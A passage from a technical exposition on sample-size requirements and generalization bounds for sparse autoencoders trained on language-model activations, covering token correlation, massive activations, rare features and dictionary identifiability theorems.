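This is a worst case, which occurs only if all tokens of a text have the same loss. If $r$ is the average correlation between the losses of two tokens from one text, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single loss, the empirical risk of a fixed dictionary has variance

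$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (T-1)\,r\big).$$

With $r = 0.01$ and $T = 1024$, the factor in brackets is 11.2, so 500 million tokens are equivalent to about 45 million independent ones. We can't get $r$ from the measurements by Lubana and colleagues, because they measured activations, and losses may be much less correlated. The variance also describes only typical fluctuations for one dictionary. A uniform bound has to control very unlikely fluctuations across a very large cover, and for that purpose $n/T$ remains the safe count.

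### Blocking

Another approach assumes that dependence fades with distance. The mixing coefficient $\beta_{\mathrm{mix}}(d)$ measures how dependent two parts of a sequence are when they are $d$ steps apart. A sequence is called β-mixing if this coefficient goes to zero as $d$ grows, as *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* (2011) explains. Yu showed in 1994 how to cut such a sequence into nearly independent blocks and use the number of blocks as the sample size. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) summarises this construction. In *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, Mohri and Rostamizadeh obtained uniform bounds for β-mixing sequences whose distribution does not change over time.

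*Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) gives a version that is easy to put numbers into. It keeps only $B$ points, separated by gaps of $d$. These points can be replaced by $B$ independent draws from the same distribution, and the two sets differ with probability at most $(B-1)\,\beta_{\mathrm{mix}}(d+1)$. Any theorem for independent data then holds for the retained points, with this probability added to its chance of failure.

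Suppose $\beta_{\mathrm{mix}}(d) = e^{-d/50}$, so that dependence fades over about 50 tokens, and allow an extra failure probability of 1%. For 500 million tokens, the gap must then be about 900 tokens, which leaves about 560,000 points, hardly better than counting contexts. Real text may mix more slowly, since a document that starts in French usually stays in French. In that case, dependence disappears only at the boundary between unrelated documents, and the number of points is again the number of documents.

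### What a shuffling buffer repairs

SAE developers know about these correlations, and most shuffle their activations. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, cites the high correlation between positions in the same document as its reason. The buffer in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) holds 163,840 tokens, with 512 drawn at random from each sequence, so it mixes about 320 sequences at a time. Each micro-batch takes 8,192 random tokens from the buffer, or about 26 per sequence, and the buffer refills before the next micro-batch. Each training step uses four micro-batches.

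Shuffling makes each batch's gradient more representative, which helps optimisation. It cannot change the effective sample size, because the empirical risk is an average over the sample and does not depend on the order.

Shuffling may bring only a small benefit for optimisation. *Gemma Scope* (2024) speculates that a perfect shuffle would not improve much on its imperfect one, but does not check this systematically. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that rules out shuffling. Batches of 2 and 32 sequences gave almost the same results, though the test covered only 25 million tokens and started from SAEs that were already trained.

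Taking fewer tokens from each text raises the information per token. With $r = 0.01$, a full context of 1,024 tokens carries as much information as 91 independent tokens, and 100 random tokens from it carry as much as 50. The language model still has to read the whole context, so this reduces only storage and SAE training. The smaller samples used by Ghosh and colleagues are better than their size suggests because they kept a random 1% of every buffer. Their 5 million tokens come from nearly all of the 490,000 contexts, while 5 million consecutive tokens would fill fewer than 5,000.

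### A few very long activations

For activations of length at most $R$, the constant $c$ in the bound is $R^2/\sqrt8$. Under a hard limit on active latents, the Lipschitz constant $L$ is also proportional to $R^2$, so $\beta$ stays the same and the whole bound grows as $R^2$. The number of activations needed for a given accuracy therefore grows roughly as $R^4$.

This matters because a few activations in language models are extremely long. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that in every model examined so far, a handful of coordinates at a single token position reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) gives factors of $10^3$ to $10^4$. These figures are for single coordinates, and the length of the whole activation grows by less. In 2,304 dimensions, one coordinate at 1,000 times the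 typical size makes the activation about 21 times as long as usual, and one at 10,000 times makes it about 208 times as long.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B. In Gemma 2 2B it carried 78%. When they filtered out activations of Qwen models above 5, 10 or 20 times the median norm, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of them, so nearly all of the outliers had norms more than 20 times the median.

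Suppose that ordinary activations have length 1 and 0.8% have length 100. These outliers account for 98.8% of the total squared length. With $R = 100$ the bound is 10,000 times larger than with $R = 1$, although the loss of an ordinary activation is at most $\frac12$ in both cases. Dividing every activation by 100 restores $R = 1$ but shrinks the ordinary losses to at most 0.00005, far too small for the bound to be informative about them.

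The theorem's alternative for unbounded activations, with its tail bound of scale $A$ and $c = 12A$, might seem to help here, since the outliers are rare. However, if a fraction $q$ of activations has length $R$, the tail bound forces

$$A \ge \frac{R^2}{\log(1/q)},$$

and $12A$ is below $R^2/\sqrt8$ only if $\log(1/q)$ exceeds 34. The outliers would have to be rarer than about two in $10^{15}$. With 0.8% of outliers at length 100, $A$ is at least 2,070 and $c$ about 24,900, compared with 3,500 for the bounded version. The alternative suits activations whose lengths have no strict limit but a genuinely light tail, and even then it is expensive. At $A = 1$, $c$ is 12 instead of 0.35, and for an SAE of the size considered below the theorem only begins to apply at about two billion activations.

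Practitioners have several repairs, and each changes what the guarantee is about.

- Dropping the first position of every text reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, as Delisle and Tan found, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.
- Ghosh and colleagues also discard activations longer than ten times a reference norm. This caps $R$ at 10 in units of that norm, and the guarantee no longer covers the discarded activations.
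- *Gemma Scope* divides all activations by one constant to make their mean squared norm 1. This makes layers comparable, but an outlier stays as long relative to the rest as it was.
- *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes SAEs that rescale every activation to the same length. The norm premise then holds exactly, and the loss measures relative error on each token.

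Another option is to clip the loss at $\frac12$, which the earlier proof also covers. The clipped loss has the same range as when $R = 1$, so $R$ affects only the Lipschitz constant inside the logarithm. The drawback is that the loss on an outlier never exceeds $\frac12$, however badly the SAE reconstructs it.

That drawback may be acceptable, because the unclipped average mostly reflects outliers anyway. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

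### The bound in numbers

Take $m = 2{,}304$, the dimension of activations in Gemma 2 2B, with $p = 16{,}384$ latents and $k = 64$. Assume in the theorem's favour that activations are independent and no longer than 1, that every code is optimal, and that the lower restricted isometry holds with $\delta = 0.5$. The ingredients of the bound are

$$mp = 37{,}748{,}736, \qquad L = 2\sqrt{\tfrac{64}{0.5}} \approx 22.63, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt8} \approx 0.3536,$$

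$$\beta = mp\,\log\frac{2\cdot 22.63\cdot 3}{0.3536} = mp\,\log 384 \approx 37{,}748{,}736 \times 5.951 \approx 2.246\times10^8 .$$

At $n = 5\times10^8$ we have $\log n \approx 20.03$ and $\beta/n \approx 0.4493$. The confidence term $u$ is negligible next to $\beta$, so

$$\eta_n \approx 3(0.3536)\sqrt{0.4493\times20.03} + 0.3536\sqrt{0.4493} \approx 3.18 + 0.24 = 3.42 .$$

The loss of an optimal code never exceeds 0.5, so a bound of 3.42 says nothing. The table continues the calculation and adds the sharper form, which replaces the product of two logarithms by a sum. (Under hard sparsity the sharper form has one extra term, which is negligible here.)

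| Activations $n$ | Bound of Gribonval and colleagues | Sharper form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5\times10^8$ | 3.42 | 0.37 |
| $4\times10^9$ | 1.27 | 0.13 |
| $2.77\times10^{10}$ | 0.50 | 0.053 |
| $3.29\times10^{12}$ | 0.050 | 0.0052 |

The second row gives the number of tokens on which *Gemma Scope* trained its SAEs with about 16,400 latents. The original bound drops below 0.5 only near 28 billion activations and reaches 0.05 near 3.3 trillion. The sharper form reaches 0.05 at about 31 billion, roughly a hundredth as many. At 500 million activations, the sharper form gives 0.37, which is technically informative but useless for an SAE whose loss is a tenth of that.

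If we count contexts of 1,024 tokens instead of tokens, $n$ falls to about 488,000, so 3.42 rises to about 90 and 0.37 to about 10. If we keep independence but allow activations of length 100 and clip the loss, 0.37 rises only to 0.47. So dependence loosens the bound more than long activations do, at least in the worst case.

The bound is this large because 500 million activations amount to only 13 for each number in the dictionary. Each activation consists of 2,304 numbers, so the data contain about 30,000 numbers for each one in the dictionary, but the proof uses only a single bounded loss from each activation.

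### Testing one SAE on fresh activations

Anyone who only wants to know the loss of a particular SAE can measure it. Fix the SAE, draw $N$ fresh independent activations, and clip its loss at 0.5. There is now one function to control instead of a whole class, so the covering number disappears. Hoeffding's inequality holds with 95% confidence at

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{8N}}, \qquad\text{and for } N = 10^6 \text{ this is}\quad \sqrt{\frac{3.689}{8\times10^6}} \approx 0.0007 .$$

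The test includes the encoder's errors and needs no assumption about the dictionary, the penalty or the training. If a thousand SAEs are tested on the same activations, their measured risks are all within 0.0012 of their population risks, with the same confidence. The activations must be independent, so the million activations should come from a million different texts. If they fill 977 contexts of 1,024 tokens, the test only guarantees accuracy to within 0.022.

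This makes the uniform bound unnecessary for judging a finished SAE. However, the test cannot show whether another dictionary would have done better. The uniform bound limits the possible improvement to $2\eta_n + \rho$, where $\rho$ is the gap between the empirical risk that training reached and the lowest possible empirical risk.

Even here, measurement can replace much of the theory. The best dictionary $D^\star$ depends on the distribution and not on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, without a cover. Inserting this into the earlier three-bracket decomposition gives

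$$F(\hat D) - F(D^\star) \;\le\; \big[F(\hat D) - F_n(\hat D)\big] + \rho + \gamma_n ,$$

where $\gamma_n$ is the one-dictionary error for $n$ activations, about 0.00003 at 500 million independent ones. The bracket is the difference between test loss and training loss, which anyone with fresh data can estimate. The unknown part is $\rho$, and the uniform bound does not supply it either.

The uniform bound remains useful for statements that no finite set of tests can cover. Researchers can use it to work out how large a sample suffices before they see any data. It also implies that every dictionary with nearly the lowest empirical risk has nearly the lowest population risk, even if nobody has trained it. Proofs that minimisers converge as data accumulate rely on this property, and Ghosh and colleagues assume it in their theorem about matching SAEs.

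### One pass or many

The role of $n$ depends on whether training reuses its data. Ghosh and colleagues use each activation once and then discard it. The loss on a new activation is computed before the SAE has been trained on it, so it is an unbiased estimate of the current SAE's population risk. The average of these losses over the last million activations estimates the average population risk of the SAEs from that stretch of training to within the same 0.0007. In single-pass training, the training curve is therefore almost a held-out test, but a buffer spreads the tokens of one text over several batches, so an SAE may already have been trained on the neighbours of a "new" activation.

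Delisle and Tan, by contrast, stored 5 million activations and trained for 20,000 steps on batches of 4,096, drawn with replacement. That is 82 million draws, or about 16 per activation. The deviation bound still uses $n$ = 5 million. The loss on those activations is no longer an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, because the SAE has adapted to them.

*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) distinguishes the number of unique activations from the total number of presentations. When the total is fixed, explained variance levels off as the stored set of unique activations grows. Replaying a set of roughly the size at which it levels off cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64. But explained variance is an average over tokens, so it can level off long before the stored set contains all the features.

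### Features that the average loss cannot register

Consider a feature that is active on one token in $10^8$. Suppose the SAE misses it entirely, and each miss costs the maximum of 0.5. The population risk then rises by

$$10^{-8}\times 0.5 = 5\times10^{-9},$$

which is about 136,000 times smaller than the margin of the held-out test with a million activations. An SAE could miss 136,000 such features, eight times as many as it has latents in the example, before the total reached that margin. A single feature reaches it only if it is active on at least one token in 740, and again only if every miss costs the maximum. So two SAEs with indistinguishable test losses can differ in every feature rarer than that.

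The expected number of occurrences in a dataset is simply $n$ times the feature's frequency.

| Unique activations | One token in $10^6$ | One token in $10^7$ | One token in $10^8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 500 million | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| 4 billion | 4,000 | 400 | 40 |

Repeated passes over the same data do not change these numbers. A set of 5 million stored activations has a 95% chance of containing no example of the rarest of the three features, and if it contains none, sixteen passes over it will not produce one.

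For independent draws, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* gives the probability that a feature of frequency $q$ is missing from $n$ activations as $(1-q)^n$, or roughly $e^{-nq}$. If the feature is expected to occur five times, this probability is 0.7%. The paper adds that when activations are correlated, the formula is only a motivation, not a guarantee. The correction can be large for rare features. For example, a feature for an obscure chemical compound tends to fire many times in the few documents that discuss the compound. If it fires ten times in each of them, five expected occurrences correspond to an expected 0.5 documents, and the probability that the feature is missing is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%.

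The same reasoning shows how much data it takes to see every feature at least once. For 16,384 features that are each active on one token in $10^8$, a union bound gives

$$n \ge 10^8\,\log\frac{16{,}384}{0.05} \approx 1.3\times10^9$$

for 95% confidence if tokens are independent. If each feature comes in bursts of ten, the number is 13 billion.

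## When sparse data determine the dictionary, and how many samples that takes

An accurate estimate of the loss is not enough to identify the directions that generated the activations. On the round cloud, every rotation of the dictionary had the same population risk, whereas points at the four compass directions determined a single dictionary. Uniqueness theorems give conditions under which data determine the dictionary, mostly for exactly sparse codes and exact reconstructions. Applying them to an SAE also requires inferring from a nearly minimal loss that the atoms are nearly correct, and that inference requires many samples.

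### Unique up to order and scale

No data can fix the order or the length of the atoms. If $P$ is a permutation matrix and $\Lambda$ an invertible diagonal matrix, then

$$Dz = (DP\Lambda)\,(\Lambda^{-1}P^\top z),$$

so the reordered and rescaled dictionary $DP\Lambda$ reconstructs every activation equally well, with codes that are just as sparse. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, therefore call a sparse coding of a data set unique if every other dictionary with $p$ atoms that reproduces the data with $k$-sparse codes has this form. Atoms of length one leave only their signs open, and non-negative codes settle the signs too.

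The limit on the number of atoms is essential. A dictionary with one atom per activation reproduces any data set with $k = 1$.

The case $k = 1$ has a short proof. Take $p$ activations $x_i = c_i d_i$, one for each atom, with $c_i \neq 0$ and no two atoms parallel. Suppose a rival dictionary with $p$ atoms also reproduces each activation with a single atom, so that

$$c_i d_i = c_i'\, d'_{\pi(i)}$$

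for some assignment $\pi$. If $\pi$ sent two indices $i$ and $j$ to the same rival atom, $d_i$ and $d_j$ would both be parallel to it and hence to each other, which the assumption excludes. So $\pi$ is one-to-one, and since both dictionaries have $p$ atoms, it is a permutation. Each rival atom is a rescaled true atom. Seeing every feature alone once is enough, and $p$ activations can do that.

### What several active features require

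When $k = 2$, each activation lies in a plane spanned by two atoms, say $d_1$ and $d_2$. Any two non-parallel vectors in that plane can reproduce the activation equally well, so that plane alone doesn't identify the atoms. A second plane, spanned by $d_1$ and $d_3$, meets the first only in the line through $d_1$, which determines $d_1$ up to scale. Each feature therefore has to appear in combination with different features.

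The general argument also requires that different codes give different activations. The spark condition is that this holds for all $k$-sparse codes, or equivalently that any $2k$ atoms are linearly independent. For a finite dictionary, this is the same as the lower restricted isometry bound for $2k$-sparse codes with some $\delta < 1$.

The next step is a counting argument. Activations from one true support (one set of $k$ active features) might have many different supports in a rival dictionary, which has $\binom{p}{k}$ possible supports. If the data contain more than $(k-1)\binom{p}{k}$ activations from the same true support, at least $k$ of them must share a rival support. If every set of $k$ of these activations is linearly independent, the $k$ that share a rival support span the true support's whole $k$-dimensional subspace, so the rival support spans the same subspace. Once this holds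 for every true support, the atoms can be recovered by intersecting the subspaces, using a combinatorial lemma of Hillar and Sommer.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein had proved a theorem of this kind in 2006, using $(k+1)\binom{p}{k}$ activations. As Hillar and Sommer point out, it assumes that the rival dictionary also satisfies the spark condition and that both sets of codes avoid certain coincidences. Their own theorem restricts only the rival's size and the sparsity of its codes. That makes it more relevant to trained SAEs, because checking whether a given dictionary satisfies the spark condition is NP-hard. It needs a larger sample, $k\binom{p}{k}^2$ activations, if one set of codes has to work for every dictionary. With random coefficients and a fixed true dictionary, $k+1$ activations from each support are again enough.

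For $p = 16{,}384$ and $k = 2$, the smaller count is about 400 million, which is feasible for SAE training. For $k = 64$, it is about $10^{182}$, so no dataset will ever contain all combinations of 64 features.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that the data need not cover every possible support. Their result requires that the supports containing any given feature have only that feature in common, and that every feature belong to the same number of supports. For example, 16,384 features can be arranged in a grid of 128 rows and 128 columns, with each row and each column as one support. Each feature is then the only one shared by its row and column, so 256 supports of 128 features suffice. The number of activations required within each support remains astronomical, because the counting step in the proof is unchanged.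 In simulations with small examples, the argument succeeded with a small fraction of the guaranteed number, and how many activations are necessary is an open problem.

Their version can also hold without the full spark condition. Take the atoms $e_1, \dots, e_5$ and $v = e_1 + e_3 + e_5$, with $k = 2$. Then $v - e_1 = e_3 + e_5$, so two different 2-sparse codes give the same vector and the condition fails. But if only neighbours in the cyclic order $e_1, \dots, e_5, v$ are ever active together, the pair $e_3, e_5$ never occurs, and the data still determine all six atoms.

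### Noise and a dictionary of the wrong size

With noise, the rival dictionary only has to reconstruct each noise-free activation to within some distance $\epsilon$. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that if $\epsilon$ is small enough, the rival dictionary's atoms are within a constant times $\epsilon$ of the true ones, after reordering and rescaling.

For $k = 1$, unit atoms and coefficients of size at least 1, the constant is 1, and $\epsilon$ must be less than half the distance between the two closest atoms, counting an atom and its negative as the same. In their example, the atoms $e_1$ and $e_2$ are orthogonal and half the distance is 0.71. At that error, the single atom $(e_1+e_2)/2$ can replace both, so the data no longer determine the dictionary. For two atoms with a cosine of 0.95, the limit drops to 0.16. For larger $k$, the constant also depends on the angles between the subspaces and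 is hard to compute.

Current SAEs have errors far above any such limit. The TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues fitted to Pythia-160M, with $k = 40$, had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1. If an activation combined 40 orthogonal features at equal strength, each would contribute 0.025 to its squared length. The SAE's error is therefore as large as the error from omitting six or seven of the 40 features from every activation.

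Nobody knows the true number of features either, so an SAE may have too many latents. If the rival dictionary has $\bar p$ atoms instead of $p$, the theorem still guarantees recovery of at least $p - (r-1)(\bar p - p)$ true atoms, provided that $\bar p(r-1) < pr$. In the grid example $r = 2$, so with 100 surplus atoms the guarantee still covers at least 16,284 of the 16,384 true atoms. If each feature belonged to 64 supports ($r = 64$), the theorem would apply only with at most 260 surplus atoms.

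### From low risk to close atoms

Training doesn't drive the loss to zero. The uniform deviation bound gives a dictionary whose population risk is at most $2\eta + \rho$ above the minimum, where $\eta$ is the deviation and $\rho$ the optimisation gap. To conclude that its atoms are close to those of the best dictionary $D^\star$, we also have to know how fast the risk rises away from $D^\star$. Let $\mathrm{dist}(D, D^\star)$ be the largest angle between matched atoms under the best one-to-one matching, and define

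$$\psi(\theta) = \inf\{F(D) - F(D^\star) \,:\, \mathrm{dist}(D, D^\star) \ge \theta\}.$$

If $2\eta + \rho < \psi(\theta)$, every atom of the trained dictionary lies within $\theta$ of its partner. On the round cloud, $\psi(\theta)$ is zero for small $\theta$, so no value of $\eta$ satisfies this condition at those angles.

For the compass points we can calculate it. Let the four points be equally likely, with four unit atoms, $k = 1$ and non-negative coefficients. A point at an angle $\alpha$ below 90 degrees from its nearest atom has the loss $\frac12\sin^2\alpha$. Take $\theta$ below 45 degrees. If every compass point has an atom closer than $\theta$, those four atoms are all different, and the dictionary is closer than $\theta$ to the true one. Otherwise at least one point, with a quarter of the probability, has no such atom. Hence

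$$\psi(\theta) \ge \tfrac18\sin^2\theta ,$$

which is 0.0038 at 10 degrees.

The classical bound from earlier brings $2\eta$ below 0.0038 only at about 200 million points. But twenty points are usually enough, because with probability at least 98.7% they include all four directions, and then only the true atoms give zero training loss. The deviation in the classical bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, while the risk grows only as the square of the angle, so the guaranteed angle shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$. Halving it therefore takes sixteen times as many activations.

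For an SAE the numbers become absurd. Suppose that 64 of 16,384 features are active at a time, equally often and at equal strength, in activations of length 1, and ignore the overlap between atoms. Each feature is then active on one activation in 256 and supplies 1/64 of the squared length. Tilting its atom by 10 degrees out of the span of the others raises the risk by

$$\frac12\cdot\frac1{256}\cdot\frac1{64}\cdot\sin^2 10^\circ \approx 9\times10^{-7}.$$

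At $m = 2{,}304$, even the sharper form of the uniform bound needs about $6\times10^{20}$ activations to get $2\eta$ below this. A feature of the same strength that is active on one token in $10^8$ would raise the risk by only $2\times10^{-12}$.

### Two SAEs from one distribution

The theorem of Ghosh and colleagues on full and reduced training sets builds this step into its assumptions. It has four premises.

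- Both runs share a population objective, which means the same architecture, preprocessing, sparsity mechanism, loss weights and weighting of activations. A random subsample preserves the weighting. A rule that favours unusual activations does not, and the two runs may then have different optima.
- Both empirical risks converge uniformly to the population risk. The bounds of the earlier sections supply this for independent activations and a clipped loss. BatchTopK fits the premise only with batches, not activations, as the unit.
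- Training approaches the lowest empirical risk as the number of activations grows. More data cannot secure this premise, because it concerns the optimiser.
- All minimisers of the population risk have the same encoder and decoder directions, up to one common reordering, and every other set of directions has a risk higher by a positive margin. This is the condition $\psi > 0$, extended to the encoder. An SAE with a latent that never fires violates it, since that latent's directions do not affect the loss.

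Under these premises, for any fixed fraction $q > 0$ of the data, the distance between the two sets of encoder directions and the distance between the two sets of decoder directions both go to zero in probability. If the best matching is also unique by a fixed margin and each feature has the same index in both sets, matching the SAEs by their encoders and by their decoders eventually gives the same pairs. Ghosh and colleagues warn that such agreement means little for a finite sample, because both matchings can pair a latent with the same partner just because there is no better one, even if the two directions are far apart.

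The theorem gives no convergence rate because none of its premises includes one, so it cannot be used to predict how closely an SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the smallest budget in the experiments, should match one trained on 500 million. The function $\psi$ would supply a rate. Once $2\eta + \rho$ is below $\psi(\theta)$ for both samples, both dictionaries are within $\theta$ of the optimum and so within $2\theta$ of each other. The previous calculation shows that this would guarantee little for SAEs of realistic size.

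### Sufficient sample sizes

A direct analysis of the loss near the true dictionary avoids uniform deviation arguments. In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) assume that a dictionary $D_0$ generated the data from $k$-sparse codes plus noise, with nonzero coefficients that are neither too small nor too large. They also allow outliers that don't follow this model. They prove that the empirical risk with an L1 penalty then has, with high probability, a local minimum close to $D_0$. On the order of $mp^3$ samples suffice. This number does not depend on the target distance $r$ between the minimum and $D_0$ if there is no noise, but a factor of $1/r^2$ seems unavoidable with noise. The result tolerates outliers as long as their share of the total energy stays below a threshold that also does not depend on $r$.

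For $m = 2{,}304$ and $p = 16{,}384$, $mp^3$ is about $10^{16}$, ignoring constants. Gemma Scope used 4 billion tokens for SAEs of this width, which is too few by a factor of 2.5 million.

The theorem also requires the Babel function from earlier, computed here over $k$ neighbouring atoms instead of $k-1$, to be at most $\frac14$. The largest cosine between any two of 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions is about 0.12, so by a rough calculation even a random dictionary meets this condition only for $k$ up to about two. Gribonval and colleagues note that intermediate steps of their proof use only restricted isometry, which may allow much larger $k$, but they leave this to future work. A local minimum near the true dictionary also does not guarantee that other minima are worse, or that training ends at the right one.

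The same paper's comparison table includes results by Geng and colleagues, who studied exact L1 minimisation, and by Agarwal and colleagues, who gave polynomial-time algorithms. For noiseless data, the sufficient sample sizes differ greatly.

| Result | Order of $n$ | At $m = 2{,}304$, $p = 16{,}384$, $k = 64$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein | $(k+1)\binom pk$ | $10^{182}$ |
| Gribonval and colleagues | $mp^3$ | $10^{16}$ |
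| Geng and colleagues | $kp^3$ | $3\times10^{14}$ |
| Agarwal and colleagues, alternating minimisation | $p^2\log p$ | $3\times10^9$ |
| Agarwal and colleagues, coefficients $\pm1$ | $p\log(mp)$ | $3\times10^5$ |

The small sample counts at the bottom hold only for very sparse codes. The result for coefficients $\pm1$ allows $k$ to grow no faster than $m^{1/5}$, which is about 5 at this size, and the one for alternating minimisation allows no faster than $m^{1/9}$, or about 2. Constants could change these limits but are unlikely to raise them to 64. Of the five results, only the first comfortably allows $k = 64$.

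### A lower bound for any method

No estimator, however much computation it uses, can escape the limit that Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2014) derive in *Performance Limits of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding*. Their model draws the $k$ active features uniformly at random, gives them Gaussian coefficients of variance $\sigma_z^2$ and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_e^2$ in each coordinate. Write $\mathrm{SNR} = \sigma_z^2/\sigma_e^2$. The estimator even knows in advance a reference dictionary within a distance $r \le 1/\sqrt p$ of the true one, measured over all entries together. In the worst case its expected squared error, summed over all entries, is still at least

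$$\min\left\{\frac{r^2}{16},\; \frac{p^2}{5120\; n\, k\,\mathrm{SNR}}\right\}.$$

The proof reduces estimation to identifying which of $e^{p/32}$ well-separated dictionaries, all inside the small ball around the reference, generated the data. An estimator with an error below the separation could do this. Identifying the dictionary takes information proportional to $p$, but $n$ samples carry only a limited amount, proportional to $n\,k\,\mathrm{SNR}$ times the squared separation, divided by $p$. Equating the two gives the $p^2/n$ in the bound.

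For a constant $k$, Jung and colleagues read this as a sample complexity of order $p^2$, which is $2.7\times10^8$ for 16,384 atoms. This scaling is useful for comparison with $mp^3$, but it isn't a threshold for SAEs, so training on 500 million tokens or more doesn't show that an SAE has enough samples. Because $r$ is at most $1/\sqrt p$, the bound never exceeds $1/(16p)$, or about $4\times10^{-6}$ for all atoms together. It stays at that ceiling below roughly $p^3/(320\,k\,\mathrm{SNR})$ samples, and it doesn't address coarser recovery, such as placing each atom within 10 degrees. The theorem also requires $m \ge 192\,k\,(9 + 2\log(p/k))$, which is about 5,450 dimensions even for $k = 1$, instead of 2,304.

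$mp^3$ is larger than $p^2$ by a factor of $mp$, about 38 million. The lower bound is due entirely to noise, since it vanishes as SNR grows, so it doesn't contradict the noiseless count of $p\log(mp)$.

### The right dictionary with the wrong codes

Recovering the dictionary need not settle which latents fire. The impossibility theorem of Nelson and colleagues rests on an explicit dictionary, and its smallest case fits in the plane. Let $k = 2$ and take the atoms

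$$e_1,\quad e_2,\quad \frac{e_1 + \kappa e_2}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}},\quad \frac{\kappa e_1 + e_2}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

The first two atoms reproduce any vector in the plane, and so do the last two. For $\kappa = \frac12$, the vector $e_1 + e_2$ has the code $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and also the code $(0, 0, 0.745, 0.745)$. One can recode any continuous encoder's reconstruction with either pair. Both new encoders are continuous and have the same error as the original, and at least one of them activates different latents than the original.

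In the general construction, all atoms lie in a single $k$-dimensional subspace, so the dictionary violates the spark condition as badly as possible. It can reconstruct well only if the activations lie close to a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions. The recoding also uses negative coefficients for some vectors, which ordinary TopK SAEs do not allow, and a single layer may not be able to compute the new encoder. The theorem shows that a stable dictionary does not imply stable codes, but it does not show how often trained dictionaries have this defect.

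Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result for two SAEs whose dictionaries satisfy the restricted isometry on the codes that occur. Suppose that two random activations sometimes share no active latents and that, for every latent, they sometimes share only that one. If both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation within an error $\epsilon$, their dictionaries and codes agree up to order and sign, with a discrepancy that goes to zero as $\epsilon$ does. When they checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, they found a gap at the step where Hillar and Sommer count supports. The activations that span a subspace for one SAE must also share a support in the other, but the original assumption did not ensure this. The repaired version assumes that on each support the coefficients have a density bounded away from zero on some region.

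They tested the idea by training pairs of SAEs from different random seeds, on synthetic data with 4,096 random true features and on activations from Pythia-160M. They measured agreement between the two SAEs in a pair as the mean absolute cosine similarity between matched atoms. The multistep encoder corrects its code five times instead of computing it in one pass.

| SAE | Error, synthetic | Agreement, synthetic | Error, Pythia | Agreement, Pythia |
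| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.858 |
| iSAE, multistep encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.797 |

On synthetic data, the disagreement nearly vanishes when the error does, as the theorem predicts. On Pythia, the SAE with the lowest error agrees least with the SAE it is paired with. The lowest error, 0.148, is far from the limit the theorem describes, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem, but lower error evidently doesn't reliably bring agreement on real activations.

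The Pythia column also bears on a suggestion in *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) that SAEs may find different features, despite the uniqueness theorems, because of weak encoders and poor optimisation. Too few dimensions are probably not the cause, since compressed sensing requires $m$ to exceed a constant times $k\log(p/k)$, and $k\log(p/k)$ is only 355 for the sizes used above. A better encoder solved the problem on synthetic data but made it slightly worse on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining problem to optimisation. The other possible cause is that real activations don't meet the theorems' conditions.

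### Atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) hypothesize that language models satisfy those conditions, and they test what follows. They assume that every representation is exactly $Dz$, where $z$ is a non-negative $k$-sparse code and the dictionary $D$ satisfies the lower restricted isometry for $2k$-sparse codes. They call the $p$ features of $D$ atomic.

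Their first theorem shows that no exact dictionary, of any size, has sparser codes than $D$ if it meets the same isometry condition. Such a dictionary with fewer atoms than $D$ needs at least $2k$ active atoms for some inputs, and one with the same size and sparsity must be $D$ itself, up to the order of its atoms. The theorem assumes that the codes are rich, meaning that for every set of $k$ features, the codes on that set do not fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. Every combination of $k$ features must therefore occur. For $k \ge 2$, a finite data set is never rich, because finitely many points always fit onto finitely many lines. The theorem concerns the space of all possible inputs and gives no bound on the number of samples needed.

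The second theorem, the recovery principle, is closer to practice because it covers a dictionary with only $\hat p < p$ atoms whose expected squared error is within a constant factor of the best for its size. Let $T(\hat p)$ be the average number of active features per input outside the $\hat p$ most frequent. Any feature whose frequency is at least a constant times $T(\hat p)$ then has a learned atom close to it and a latent that fires on nearly the same inputs. A larger SAE recovers more of the most frequent features, and it can do so without finding every feature or having the right number of latents.

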